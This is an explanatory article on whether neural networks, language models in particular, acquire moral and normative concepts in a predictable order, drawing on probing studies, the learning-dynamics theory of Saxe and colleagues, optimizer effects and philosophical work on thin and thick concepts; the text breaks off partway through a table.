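# Do neural networks acquire moral and normative concepts in a predictable order?

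## What would it mean for a network to acquire moral concepts in an order?

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and much of that text, including novels, court reports, sermons and arguments on internet forums, concerns right and wrong. A trained model can usually tell kindness from betrayal. It could not do so at the start, when its internal numbers were random, so it must have acquired the ability during training.

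Researchers have begun to ask whether neural networks learn moral distinctions in a regular order. A model might learn the difference between good and bad before the difference between cruelty and unfairness, or after it, and the order might differ between models. The question draws on machine learning, developmental psychology and moral philosophy, and several of its key words ("moral", "order", "predictable" and "acquire") have more than one meaning.

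### How a language model learns

Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text, such as "She betrayed the", and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed. If that token was "woman", and the model gave it probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and large when *p* is close to 0.

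The model's output depends on its weights, adjustable numbers of which a small language model has about a billion. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the error: how much the error would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The software moves every weight a little way downhill, takes a new batch of text and does it again. In symbols, one step of training is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the average error on the batch, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for a small step size.

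Pretraining optimizes a model only for predicting text, so if the model acquires a moral distinction in this phase, it does so because the distinction helps with prediction or is learned along with something else that does. For example, human writing continues differently after "betrayed" than after "greeted", and a model whose weights capture the difference predicts better. Developers usually follow pretraining with post-training, which turns the model into an assistant with a particular character.

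Developers periodically save a copy of a model's weights during training, called a checkpoint. The research institute Ai2, for example, has published 37 checkpoints from the early pretraining of its small model OLMo-2 1B, one for every thousand steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The model reads roughly two billion tokens between checkpoints. A researcher can run the same test on every checkpoint and note the onset, the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a fixed threshold. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely the onset can be located, and a different threshold can move it.

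### Reading a distinction from inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. OLMo-2 1B has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. The numbers have no labels, so researchers usually test whether they carry a moral distinction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read that distinction from the hidden states.

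Take the sentences "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", which come from Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*. They form a minimal pair: two sentences that differ only in the word or words that carry the distinction under test. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, a classifier cannot succeed by noticing length or grammar. The researcher runs both sentences through the model and averages the hidden states over the tokens, so that each sentence becomes a single list of numbers, *h*. A couple of hundred other pairs go through the same treatment. The probe then computes a weighted sum,

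score = w · h + b

and assigns the sentence to the moral side if the score is positive and to the neutral side if it is negative. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*. The language model itself does not change. The researcher finally tries the probe on pairs that played no part in its training, where guessing would be right half the time.

High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. It does not show that the model uses the information. It is also weak evidence of understanding, because the probe may have detected only the trace that the word "betrayed" leaves in the hidden state. Researchers therefore compare a probe with the lexical floor, the accuracy a classifier reaches from the individual words alone, ignoring how they combine. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the model may hold the distinction in a form that no weighted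 sum can recover, and averaging over the tokens discards information about their order.

Geometrically, each hidden state is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and the probe's *w* is an arrow pointing from the neutral side towards the moral side. Only the arrow's direction matters, so researchers scale it to length one. This moral direction is the line along which moral and neutral sentences separate best.

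With two probes, say one for cruelty and one for cheating, there are two directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how far they agree:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Unlike in two dimensions, two arrows chosen at random in 2,048 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.2 is well above chance.

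*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a companion paper, explains how to interpret such cosines for a whole set of moral categories. Cosines near 1 would mean that the model has a single detector for moral content that does not distinguish the categories. Cosines near 0 would mean separate detectors with nothing in common. Values in between suggest distinct categories that share something. That shared element may not be morality, since sentences about cruelty and about cheating may both be more emotional than the neutral sentences they are paired with.

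### Which concepts are moral

Moral concepts are a kind of normative concept, which concerns how things ought to be or what counts as doing them correctly. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, norms set standards that persist when people's momentary preferences change, and they give people reasons to act without physically forcing them. They apply to anyone in the same circumstances, but usually only in a given context. For example, punching someone is acceptable in a boxing match but not at dinner.

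Many norms are not moral. A child who wears pajamas to school breaks a convention. A driver who lets the parking meter run out breaks a law, which, unlike a moral rule, has a written text, set penalties and officials to apply them. Someone who spends the rent on lottery tickets is imprudent, because they neglect their own interests. A child who pushes another off a swing breaks a moral rule. The psychologist Elliot Turiel proposed a test for telling moral rules from conventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, people who treat a rule as moral think that breaking it would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it, and wrong in other places and times as well. They typically explain why by pointing to harm, injustice or someone's rights. People who treat a rule as a convention see it as local and think the right authority could change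 it.

Philosophers spent decades trying to define moral judgment without agreeing on a definition, and the anthropologist Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, still considers the boundary between moral and other norms unresolved. This matters for probing because a classifier that separates "betrayed" from "greeted" might be responding to rule-breaking of any sort. To show that a model distinguishes moral norms in particular, a researcher has to compare moral text with text about other norms. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, using sentences about social norms as the comparison.

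"Moral" is also ambiguous, because its opposite can be "non-moral" or "immoral". The betrayed/greeted pair tests the first contrast, since one sentence has moral content and the other has none. In another of Reblitz-Richardson's pairs, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. Both of those sentences have moral content, but they differ in how bad the act is. A model could learn to draw either contrast without the other. In both cases the standard is what people regard as wrong, which philosophers call the descriptive sense of morality, but no probe can settle whether people are right.

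### Thin, thick and the six foundations

Two ways of sorting moral concepts matter for the question of order. One comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who in 1985 used the term "thick" for concepts that both evaluate and describe, such as cruel, loyal, selfish and courageous. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate but describe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the difference with "selfish". Calling an act selfish marks it as bad in some way, but not every bad act is selfish, because a selfish person must also put himself ahead of others. Thin concepts are therefore more general, which may suggest that they are the broad distinctions and thick concepts are finer distinctions within them.

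The other way of sorting comes from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory which holds that human moral judgment rests on several distinct kinds of concern. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) describes five of them and mentions liberty as a proposed sixth.

| Foundation | What it concerns | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | Protecting the vulnerable from suffering | Individualizing |
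| Fairness/cheating | Honest dealing and returning what one receives | Individualizing |
| Liberty/oppression | Resisting domination by others | Individualizing |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Standing by one's group | Binding |
| Authority/subversion | Respecting rank and legitimate institutions | Binding |
| Sanctity/degradation | Keeping body and spirit pure | Binding |

The individualizing foundations protect individual people, while the binding ones hold groups together. This division goes back to *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009), which classed only care and fairness as individualizing. Liberty was not yet on the list of foundations, but Reblitz-Richardson's study of moral categories classes it as individualizing.

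The theory is about people. Graham and his co-authors think that evolution prepared the human mind to learn these concerns, and they expect their list to change. Language models have no such evolutionary history, and researchers who work with them mostly use the foundations to categorize test sentences, so that a set is not all about violence. Reblitz-Richardson, whose data set has 40 minimal pairs for each foundation, states explicitly that using the scheme implies nothing about how models represent morality.

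### Three things "order" can mean

One possible order is that a network learns the moral associations of single words before it learns moral meanings that depend on several words together. It might link "betrayed" and "murdered" with moral content long before it distinguishes a man who gives his last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger from one who gives it to a wealthy stranger. Neither "hungry" nor "wealthy" is a moral word, so the difference appears only when the adjective combines with the rest of the sentence.

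A network might also learn in a coarse-to-fine order, drawing a broad distinction before the narrower ones within it. It would group betrayal, theft and blasphemy together as moral matters before it told them apart. Some mathematical theories of learning predict this order because broad distinctions account for more of the pattern in the data. A network could conceivably do the reverse, building separate detectors for cruelty and cheating and only later representing what they have in common.

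Finally, a network might learn one moral category before another, such as care before sanctity. None of the six foundations is a subcategory of another, so an order among them would be neither coarse-to-fine nor fine-to-coarse.

These orders are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. "Betrayed" is a single word but a fairly specific concept, so a model that learns it early has not necessarily learned something broad. The difference between a lie to protect and a lie to humiliate is finer than the difference between "betrayed" and "greeted", and it also takes several words to express. If a model learns to distinguish the two lies late, either fact could be the reason. Comparing categories has a similar weakness. If the sentences written for loyalty use blunter words than those written for authority, loyalty will pass the threshold first regardless of the model.

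### Two things "predictable" can mean

Parents can predict that a baby's lower front teeth will come through first without knowing why, because that is what happens in most babies. An order of learning is predictable in the same sense if it recurs across models with different random starting weights, sizes, designs and training text.

In a stronger sense, the order is predictable only if it can be derived from the training data in advance. A researcher would measure how often words and situations occur together in the text, calculate which distinctions the network should learn first, and record the prediction before training begins. Such a derivation would also predict what order the network would learn from different text, which finding the same order in many models cannot do alone. Most language models train on similar text from the web, so an order that recurred in all of them might come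 from that text or from how such networks learn from any text. Testing more models of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

### Four things a model might acquire

"Acquiring" a moral concept can mean anything from showing a statistical trace of it to behaving well. The weakest sense is detection, where a network's hidden states separate text with moral content from text without it. To represent a moral distinction, the hidden states must also differ between kinds of moral content, such as harm and unfairness, or a lie meant to protect and one meant to humiliate. These differences must hold for sentences with new wording.

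Judgment is a further step, in which the model uses the distinction to answer someone who asks which of the two lies is worse. Action is the last step, as when a model working as an assistant refuses to write the humiliating lie when a user asks for it. In people, judgment and action are supposed to be linked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, once a person adopts a norm, it guides that person's own behavior and also serves as a standard for evaluating behavior. A language model may not work the same way.

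A model can reach one step without reaching the next. It may represent the difference between the two lies and still answer that all lying is equally wrong. It may also give the right answer by repeating a familiar phrase, without having learned a general distinction. To test whether a representation affects a judgment, researchers have to intervene, for example by shifting the hidden state along a direction and checking whether the answer changes.

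Most of the evidence on order concerns detection and representation, partly for a practical reason. Researchers can probe any checkpoint, but a model a few thousand steps into pretraining cannot yet hold a conversation about a lie or serve as an assistant.

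## Why would a network learn broad distinctions before fine ones?

In their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a simulated neural network that learned to predict the properties of plants and animals. Its hidden layer first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one species from another. Nobody had programmed this order, and the simulation did not explain why it occurred.

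Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) found a reason why networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones by studying a network simple enough to solve with algebra. Their paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, is about how people acquire concepts such as *bird* and *animal*, and does not discuss morality. But the mathematics applies to any collection of items with features, so it also yields a prediction about moral concepts if moral data have the right structure.

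### The equations

The network receives an item as a list of numbers, *x*, with a 1 in that item's position and 0 everywhere else. A first table of weights, W¹, turns *x* into a hidden layer, and a second table, W², turns the hidden layer into one prediction for each feature:

ŷ = W²W¹x

Training compares ŷ with the item's real features, *y*, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖². The network is linear, so it only multiplies and adds, whereas ordinary networks also pass their numbers through a nonlinear function between layers. Adding a second linear layer changes how the network learns, but does not let it compute anything new.

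If each nudge is small, no single example matters much. What drives learning is the item-feature correlation matrix Σ, a table with one column for each item and one row for each feature, which records how strongly they go together. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits any such table into a sum of modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a group of items, listed in *v*, to a group of features that occur together, listed in *u*. Its singular value, *s*, measures its strength and is larger when the mode accounts for more of the table.

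Saxe and colleagues assume that the weights start out small and that the inputs are uncorrelated. The modes then hardly interact, and each follows its own equation. Let *a* be the strength that a mode has reached inside the network so far. A mode has to pass through both layers, so *a* is the product of two weights, and the slope for each weight is proportional to the other. While both are small, neither can grow quickly. When they are equal, the result is

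τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the size of the training steps. The solution, equation 6 in the paper, is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

with a₀ as the starting strength. Plotted against time, this is an S-shaped curve. The mode stays near zero for a long while, rises steeply and levels off at *s*. During the early part it grows like money at compound interest, with *s* setting the interest rate, so a strong mode pulls far ahead of a weak one. The time it takes to get from a small strength ε to within ε of the final value is approximately

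t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, a mode with twice the singular value takes half as long.

### Four acts

In this invented example, a network learns about four acts. People praise two and blame the other two, and each act has one feature of its own.

| Feature | Comfort | Share | Hit | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blamed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
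| Soothes someone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives something away | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Causes pain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Breaks a rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table has two broad modes and two fine ones. One broad mode links comforting and sharing to "praised", and the other links hitting and cheating to "blamed". Both have a singular value of √3 (about 1.73). One fine mode separates comforting from sharing, and the other separates hitting from cheating. Both have a singular value of 1. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives a learning time of about 3.0τ for the broad modes and 4.6τ for the fine ones.

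In between, the network makes a mistake that it did not learn from any example. The next table shows its progress and two of its predictions. The correct values are 1 for cheating and 0 for hitting.

| Time | Broad modes learned | Fine modes learned | Prediction that cheating breaks a rule | Prediction that hitting breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 16% | 7% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2τ | 86% | 36% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
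| 3τ | 99% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4τ | 100% | 97% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The network's prediction that hitting breaks a rule peaks near 0.25 at about 2τ and then fades. On its own, the "blamed" mode would give both blamed acts a value of 0.5 for "breaks a rule", because half of the blamed acts have that feature. The mode that separates hitting from cheating corrects this by adding 0.5 for cheating and subtracting 0.5 for hitting, but the network learns it later.

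Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations. In their example, the network starts to predict that salmon can fly, because it has learned what animals have in common before it has learned how birds differ from fish. They compare this with children who say that worms have bones, which the children could not have learned by looking at worms. The total error never increases during training, but the error on a few individual facts grows for a time because the network improves fastest overall by getting the broad pattern right. The wider the gap between the two singular values, the longer these errors last.

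The same equations describe how a partly trained network generalizes new information. Suppose it learns that hitting gets a child sent home. The paper's formula extends this fact to other acts according to how similar their hidden-layer representations are. By this formula, the expectation that cheating also gets a child sent home is 0.61 at 2τ and 0.27 by the end of training. For comforting and sharing, it is zero at both points. So a network that has learned little more than the broad distinction generalizes too widely within each half, and its generalizations narrow as it learns the fine modes.

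### Why depth matters

With a single layer of weights, the order almost disappears. Each mode then obeys τ db/dt = s − b, where *b* is its current strength, and the learning time becomes τ ln(s/ε). A strong mode still grows faster in absolute terms, but its final strength is proportionally larger, so all modes reach the same fraction of their final strength, such as half or 90%, at the same time. For the four acts, the formula gives 5.2τ for the broad modes and 4.6τ for the fine ones. They differ only because ε is measured as an absolute distance. A single-layer network that starts from zero never predicts that hitting breaks a rule, because the two contributions cancel at every step.

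The data are identical in both cases, so stages require more than a strong statistical pattern. The weights must also multiply one another, as they do in any network with more than one layer.

### Why broad distinctions are often stronger

To get a result that did not depend on a small hand-made table, Saxe and colleagues generated data with a process that imitates evolution. Each feature starts at the root of a family tree as +1 or −1, at random, and passes down the branches to the items at the tips, with a small chance of flipping sign at every branch. Over many features, items with a recent common ancestor agree on most of them, and distant relatives agree on fewer.

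For a regular tree, the squared singular value of a distinction is proportional to any item's total similarity to everything in its own category (including itself) minus its total similarity to everything in a neighboring category. In the four-act example, similarity is the number of shared features. Hitting has a similarity of 2 with itself, 1 with cheating and 0 with the praised acts. The difference is therefore 2 + 1 − 0 = 3 for the broad distinction and 2 − 1 = 1 for the fine one. The square roots are the singular values given above.

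A larger tree with eight species (two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers) shows how the strengths fall from level to level. If features flip on 15% of branches, a rate the paper uses in one of its simulations, the similarity between two birds is 0.49, between a bird and a fish 0.24, and between a bird and a tree 0.12. The formula then gives strengths of 1.50 for animals against plants, 1.01 for birds against fish and 0.51 for one bird against the other. Broad distinctions are stronger because more items contribute to them. If every branch splits into the same number of smaller branches, the time needed to learn a distinction grows exponentially with its depth in the tree.

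### When the broadest distinction does not come first

People sometimes favor a middle level of category over the broadest one. They are quicker to call a pictured robin a bird than an animal or a robin, and they often learn the middle level first even in artificial learning experiments that control how often each item appears. Saxe and colleagues note that the naming studies involve older learners, while infants who cannot yet speak seem to start with broad categories, so the two findings may be compatible. They still asked what kind of data would lead a network to learn a middle level first.

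The answer is data in which neighboring categories are opposites. Suppose that birds and fish in the eight-species example had a similarity of −0.24 instead of 0.24, so that they differed on more features than they shared. Suppose also that the same was true of trees and flowers, and that everything else stayed the same.

| Distinction | Squared strength, neighbors alike (0.24) | Squared strength, neighbors opposed (−0.24) |
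|---|---|---|
| Animals or plants | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| Birds or fish, trees or flowers | 1.01 | 1.97 |
| One species or its closest relative | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The network now learns the middle level first, by a wide margin. The opposition between birds and fish strengthens the distinction between them and leaves little that all animals share. The data still form a perfect hierarchy, so hierarchy alone does not guarantee that a network will learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

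A category can also be too weak to learn at all. Consider a group of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f features, hidden among Nₒ items and N_f features in total. Each of the shared features appears with probability *p* inside the group, and every other combination of item and feature has probability *q*. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

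The first part measures how clearly the shared features stand out from the background, and the second measures how large the category is. If C is 1 or less, the network does not find the category, and the modes it learns have no overlap with the real grouping. This result holds for large data sets in which the category is only a small part.

For instance, with 1,000 items, 1,600 features, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26. A category of 35 items and 35 features has a coherence of 0.97, and the network does not learn it. Saxe and colleagues call the threshold permissive and say that the network can easily learn the 40 by 40 category. But by their formula, the cosine between the learned feature pattern and the true one is only about 0.43 for a category of that size, so the network learns the category only imprecisely. Coherence has to be well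 above 1 for a good match.

The modes also depend on the whole data set, so they need not match the categories that a person would name. One of the paper's examples uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Adding a single feature, such as "brightly colored", to the canary and the rose leaves the division between animals and plants roughly as it was, but the finer modes now group the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak, even though the salmon's own features have not changed. Features such as male and female occur across species, and they add modes that don't correspond to any level of the species tree.

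The theory predicts that a network learns the strongest pattern first. In some data, the strongest pattern is the broadest distinction, but we cannot tell from the mathematics whether this is true of moral data.

### Does the theory carry over to language models?

A language model departs from the derivation's assumptions because it is nonlinear, is not trained on squared error, and has overlapping inputs.

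Linearity is perhaps the least worrying of these assumptions, because Rogers and McClelland's network was nonlinear and produced the sequence anyway. Researchers have seen related behavior in a range of other networks. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that training begins with an essentially linear classifier and adds complexity later, though it left open why this happens and how best to measure complexity. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) takes up the same theme, and *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) applies it to the type of network behind today's language models. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), theorists have proved stepwise learning, with long plateaus and sudden drops in error, only for linear networks and some two-layer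 nonlinear networks, and it remains an open problem for deeper nonlinear networks.

A statistic can be simple without reflecting a broad distinction. For example, how often "of" precedes "the" is a very simple statistic, but it describes two specific words rather than a broad category.

The starting weights matter more, because the S-shaped curves appear only when these are small. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) summarizes a line of work in which gradient descent learns solutions of gradually increasing rank, which roughly means adding one mode after another. It distinguishes small starting weights from a "lazy" regime that begins from large ones. Saxe and colleagues state that their solution does not apply to a network that already contains substantial knowledge. It may therefore describe early pretraining, but it does not describe post-training, which starts from a model already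 trained on an enormous amount of text.

The assumption of uncorrelated inputs is false for language. In the four-act example, the inputs for "hit" and "cheat" are unrelated before training, but real sentences share words and grammar, so "She hit the boy" and "She helped the boy" overlap from the start. This overlap can couple the modes, in which case the formula for the learning time no longer holds exactly.

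In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) adapted the theory to a model that predicts the next word. Their items are contexts, such as "She betrayed the", their features are the words that can come next, and the matrix records which words follow which contexts in the training text. They showed that the time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its singular value, as in the original theory, but only for squared error. Language models minimize −log *p* instead, which makes the modes influence one another. Squared error is a reasonable approximation near the start of training, when the weights are small, but whether the result holds later is an open question. The analysis also lets the hidden state for every context vary freely and assumes that it contains at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, which is rarely true in practice.

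Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that hunts in groups is …". After 20 passes through the data, it distinguished animals from plants. It learned narrower groups, such as the organisms that live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes. The network was nonlinear and trained to predict words, so the order does not depend on the simplifications in the proof. But the sentences were artificial and based on a clear hierarchy of plants and animals.

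Modes are harder to interpret in real text. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis extracted them from samples of simple stories and Wikipedia articles, single modes often had no clear meaning. Combinations of five to seven modes did pick out recognizable groups, but mostly grammatical ones, such as past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. They attribute this to the small samples and short contexts. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) computed singular values for next-token statistics from the Pile, a large collection of text. Modes often linked many contexts to one continuation that far outweighed the others, which reflects a common phrase more than a broad category. If a language model learns the strongest patterns first, much of what it learns early will be frequent phrases and grammar, and it will learn a broad moral distinction early only if that pattern is about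 as strong.

### Experiments on language

Researchers have tested the order more directly by examining checkpoints of language models. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, trained a transformer on an invented language with three nested levels of word categories. Every sentence had words from categories M, N, P and Q in that order, with a filler word at one end. Each half of the N words appeared only with one half of the P words, and each quarter of the P words only with one quarter of the Q words. The model took 24,000 training steps to separate the main categories, 69,000 to find the halves and 134,000 to find the quarters, out of 150,000 in total.

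Until the model learned the finer rules, it overgeneralized because it did not yet distinguish which Q words could follow a given P word. This error is like expecting hitting to break a rule. Wang and colleagues later trained a hundred models on the language, and they conclude that such models begin with the most abstract patterns and then constrain them. They designed the language as a tidy hierarchy, so the result supports the theory where its conditions hold but does not show how often natural language meets them.

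*Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) examined checkpoints of GPT-2 small, a version of an early OpenAI language model trained on natural text from web pages, to test whether it learned how a class of verbs behaves before the quirks of single verbs. Verbs of giving and verbs of motion both take "to", for example, but people give things to recipients and go to places. For each verb, Jian and Manning recorded which words the model predicted after phrases such as "gave … to the" and "goes to the", and measured how much these predictions differed between verbs.

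The difference between the giving class and the motion class appeared about 50 training steps before any differences within the classes. In another pair of classes (verbs such as "speak with" and verbs such as "spray with"), the two kinds of difference appeared at the same time. The pattern held in three runs with different random seeds. Jian and Manning also built a comparison model that only counts which words occur with each verb. In that model, individual verbs diverged before the classes did, so the order found in GPT-2 does not follow from word counts alone. The result is modest, since 50 steps is a tiny part of a run of 400,000 and the experiment covers only one small model and two levels of generality, but it does show that the broader difference did not appear after the finer ones in GPT-2.

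Other work concerns what models have learned by the end of training. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains that word-embedding models, which assign a list of numbers to each word, learn the strongest modes, or patterns, in a table of how often words appear near each other. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) builds on this and measures how often words in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific, appear together. The closer two words were in WordNet, the more often they appeared together, and this tendency fell roughly exponentially with distance.

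Nava and Wyart proved that in an idealized tree with this property, the strongest mode that separates categories divides the largest branches, and weaker ones divide smaller branches. They found the predicted pattern in real word embeddings and in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. It appeared for trees of organisms and for trees under the heading "cognition", which matters here because moral concepts are abstract too. In Saxe's theory, the network learns stronger modes earlier. But Nava and Wyart measured strength in trained models, and they say that extending their theory to how transformers learn over time is a challenge for the field.

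### Parts before wholes

A second body of theory also predicts hierarchical learning, but with a different kind of hierarchy. In 2024 Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues published a study of the random hierarchy model, a method for generating artificial data. The method starts with a label, replaces it with a short string of symbols according to fixed rules, then replaces each symbol with another string, and so on for several levels. The network must recover the label from the final string alone.

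A network can succeed by first learning which symbols at the bottom belong together, then which of these groups form larger groups. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep convolutional networks, a type often used for images, can learn the data level by level. The amount of data limits how far a network gets. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes a result in which a finite training set restricts the network to correlations within a certain range, as if it could see only part of the string.

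*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) looked for the same progression in real language. It trained a diffusion model, which generates text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right, on about ten billion tokens of web text. As training went on, words far apart in the model's output became more strongly related, and the text was coherent over longer stretches.

This sequence runs from small parts to large wholes, while Saxe's runs from broad categories to narrow ones. A network could follow both, learning "blamed" before "breaks a rule" and phrases before paragraphs. If a model is late to distinguish a lie that protects someone from one that humiliates someone, either theory could explain the delay.

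### The choice of optimizer

Saxe's derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Developers generally train networks with more elaborate rules, called optimizers. Adam has long been the default, but the newer Muon has spread quickly because it trains networks faster. DeepSeek used Muon for its V4 model.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, explain how this choice can reverse the order. Muon rescales each update to be equally large in every direction it contains. In a simplified version of Muon, all modes grow at the same speed, and the weaker ones finish first because they have less far to grow. The learning time is proportional to √s, whereas under gradient descent it is roughly proportional to 1/s. For the four acts, the fine modes would take about three-quarters as long as the broad ones, and the network would never come to expect hitting to break a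 rule.

To see whether this carries over to a nonlinear network, Dragutinović and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, adding to each picture one bright pixel whose position indicated the correct answer. With Muon, the classifier began to use the pixel as well as the digit's shape early in training. With gradient descent, it relied on shape alone for much longer. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger pattern, the classifier trained with gradient descent was worse than the one trained with Muon at recognizing digits without the pixel. The classifier was trained on −log *p*, like a language model, so this is also some evidence that the strongest-first rule holds without squared error.

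The optimizer also affected what the networks ended up learning. In another experiment, a network had to apply one simple rule across seven kinds of input and output, but saw only some of the pairings in training. With gradient descent, it learned the shared rule and got the unseen pairings right, while with simplified Muon it memorized the pairings it had seen. The paper's theorems do not cover Adam, which is used to train many language models, so Saxe's theory gives only a plausible guess about the order in which those models learn distinctions.

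## Are moral distinctions arranged so that broad ones would come first?

Under the theory, networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones only if the data form a tree whose upper branches are the strongest patterns. Animals and plants roughly meet this condition, because every robin is a bird and every bird is an animal. It is less clear that cruelty and cheating relate to badness in the same way. Philosophers have debated that relation in human thought since the 1950s.

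### Good and bad, or cruel and kind

R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), treated thin concepts as basic. On this view a thick concept is a description with a thin evaluation added, so "rude" might mean "bad for causing offense by showing a lack of respect". Bernard Williams disagreed. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members judge one another only in thick terms and never step back from their customs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought that people arrive at the concepts of good and bad by reflecting on whether their society's practices are right. Few philosophers state outright that thick concepts come first. Susan Hurley held that neither kind has priority, since each depends on the other.

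John McDowell gave an argument against Hare's analysis. He argued that an outsider who cannot even imagine sharing a community's sexual morality could not predict from neutral descriptions which new acts its members would call lewd. Margaret Little made a similar point about cruelty. It can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt or leave a person off a guest list, but a painful spinal tap is not cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel acts share without using "cruel". Defenders of thin concepts can reply that the description need not settle every case. "Selfish" could mean "bad because of some particular way of putting oneself first", with the details left open.

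If learning followed Hare's analysis, a learner would acquire good and bad first and attach descriptions to them later. If it followed Williams's, the learner would start with concepts like kind and cruel, and bad would emerge later as something that cruelty, treachery and similar concepts have in common. Hurley's position suggests that broad and specific concepts develop together. Rosalind Hursthouse has claimed that even toddlers know what it takes to follow the rule "Be kind to your brother". This suggests that thick concepts such as kind are learned early, but she offered it as a philosophical observation.

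None of these positions settles the order of learning, because conceptual priority concerns what someone must grasp to have a concept, or which concepts explain others. Hydrogen and oxygen explain what water is, yet children learn about water first. In the four-act example, "blamed" was only a label shared by hitting and cheating, but the network learned it before it told the two acts apart because both contributed to the pattern. Williams could therefore be right about concepts even if a network learns the thin distinction first. Hare could also be right even if a network detects cruelty early, from words for pain and injury, before its hidden states contain anything corresponding to badness.

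The philosophers Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas came closest to describing a tree when they proposed that brutal is a way of being bad just as red is a way of being colored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* describes two differences that cause trouble for this theory. An act can be both selfish and brutal, whereas nothing can be red and yellow all over. Also, a red thing must be colored, but a rude act need not be bad, since rudeness is sometimes neutral or even called for.

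### One act in several categories

A teacher who passes a struggling student out of sympathy is kind to that student and unfair to the others. A tree of moral concepts would have to put the act under either kindness or unfairness. W. D. Ross built his moral theory around such conflicts. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs, showing gratitude, being just, helping others and not harming them. He did not derive them from one principle or rank them in a fixed order. If someone could prevent a serious accident by breaking a promise to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, the promise would still count, but helping would matter more.

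A small invented table shows what a network would do with two cross-cutting categories. A 1 means an act has a quality, and a −1 means it has the opposite.

| Feature | Kind and fair | Kind but unfair | Fair but unkind | Unkind and unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fairness | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Overall verdict | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

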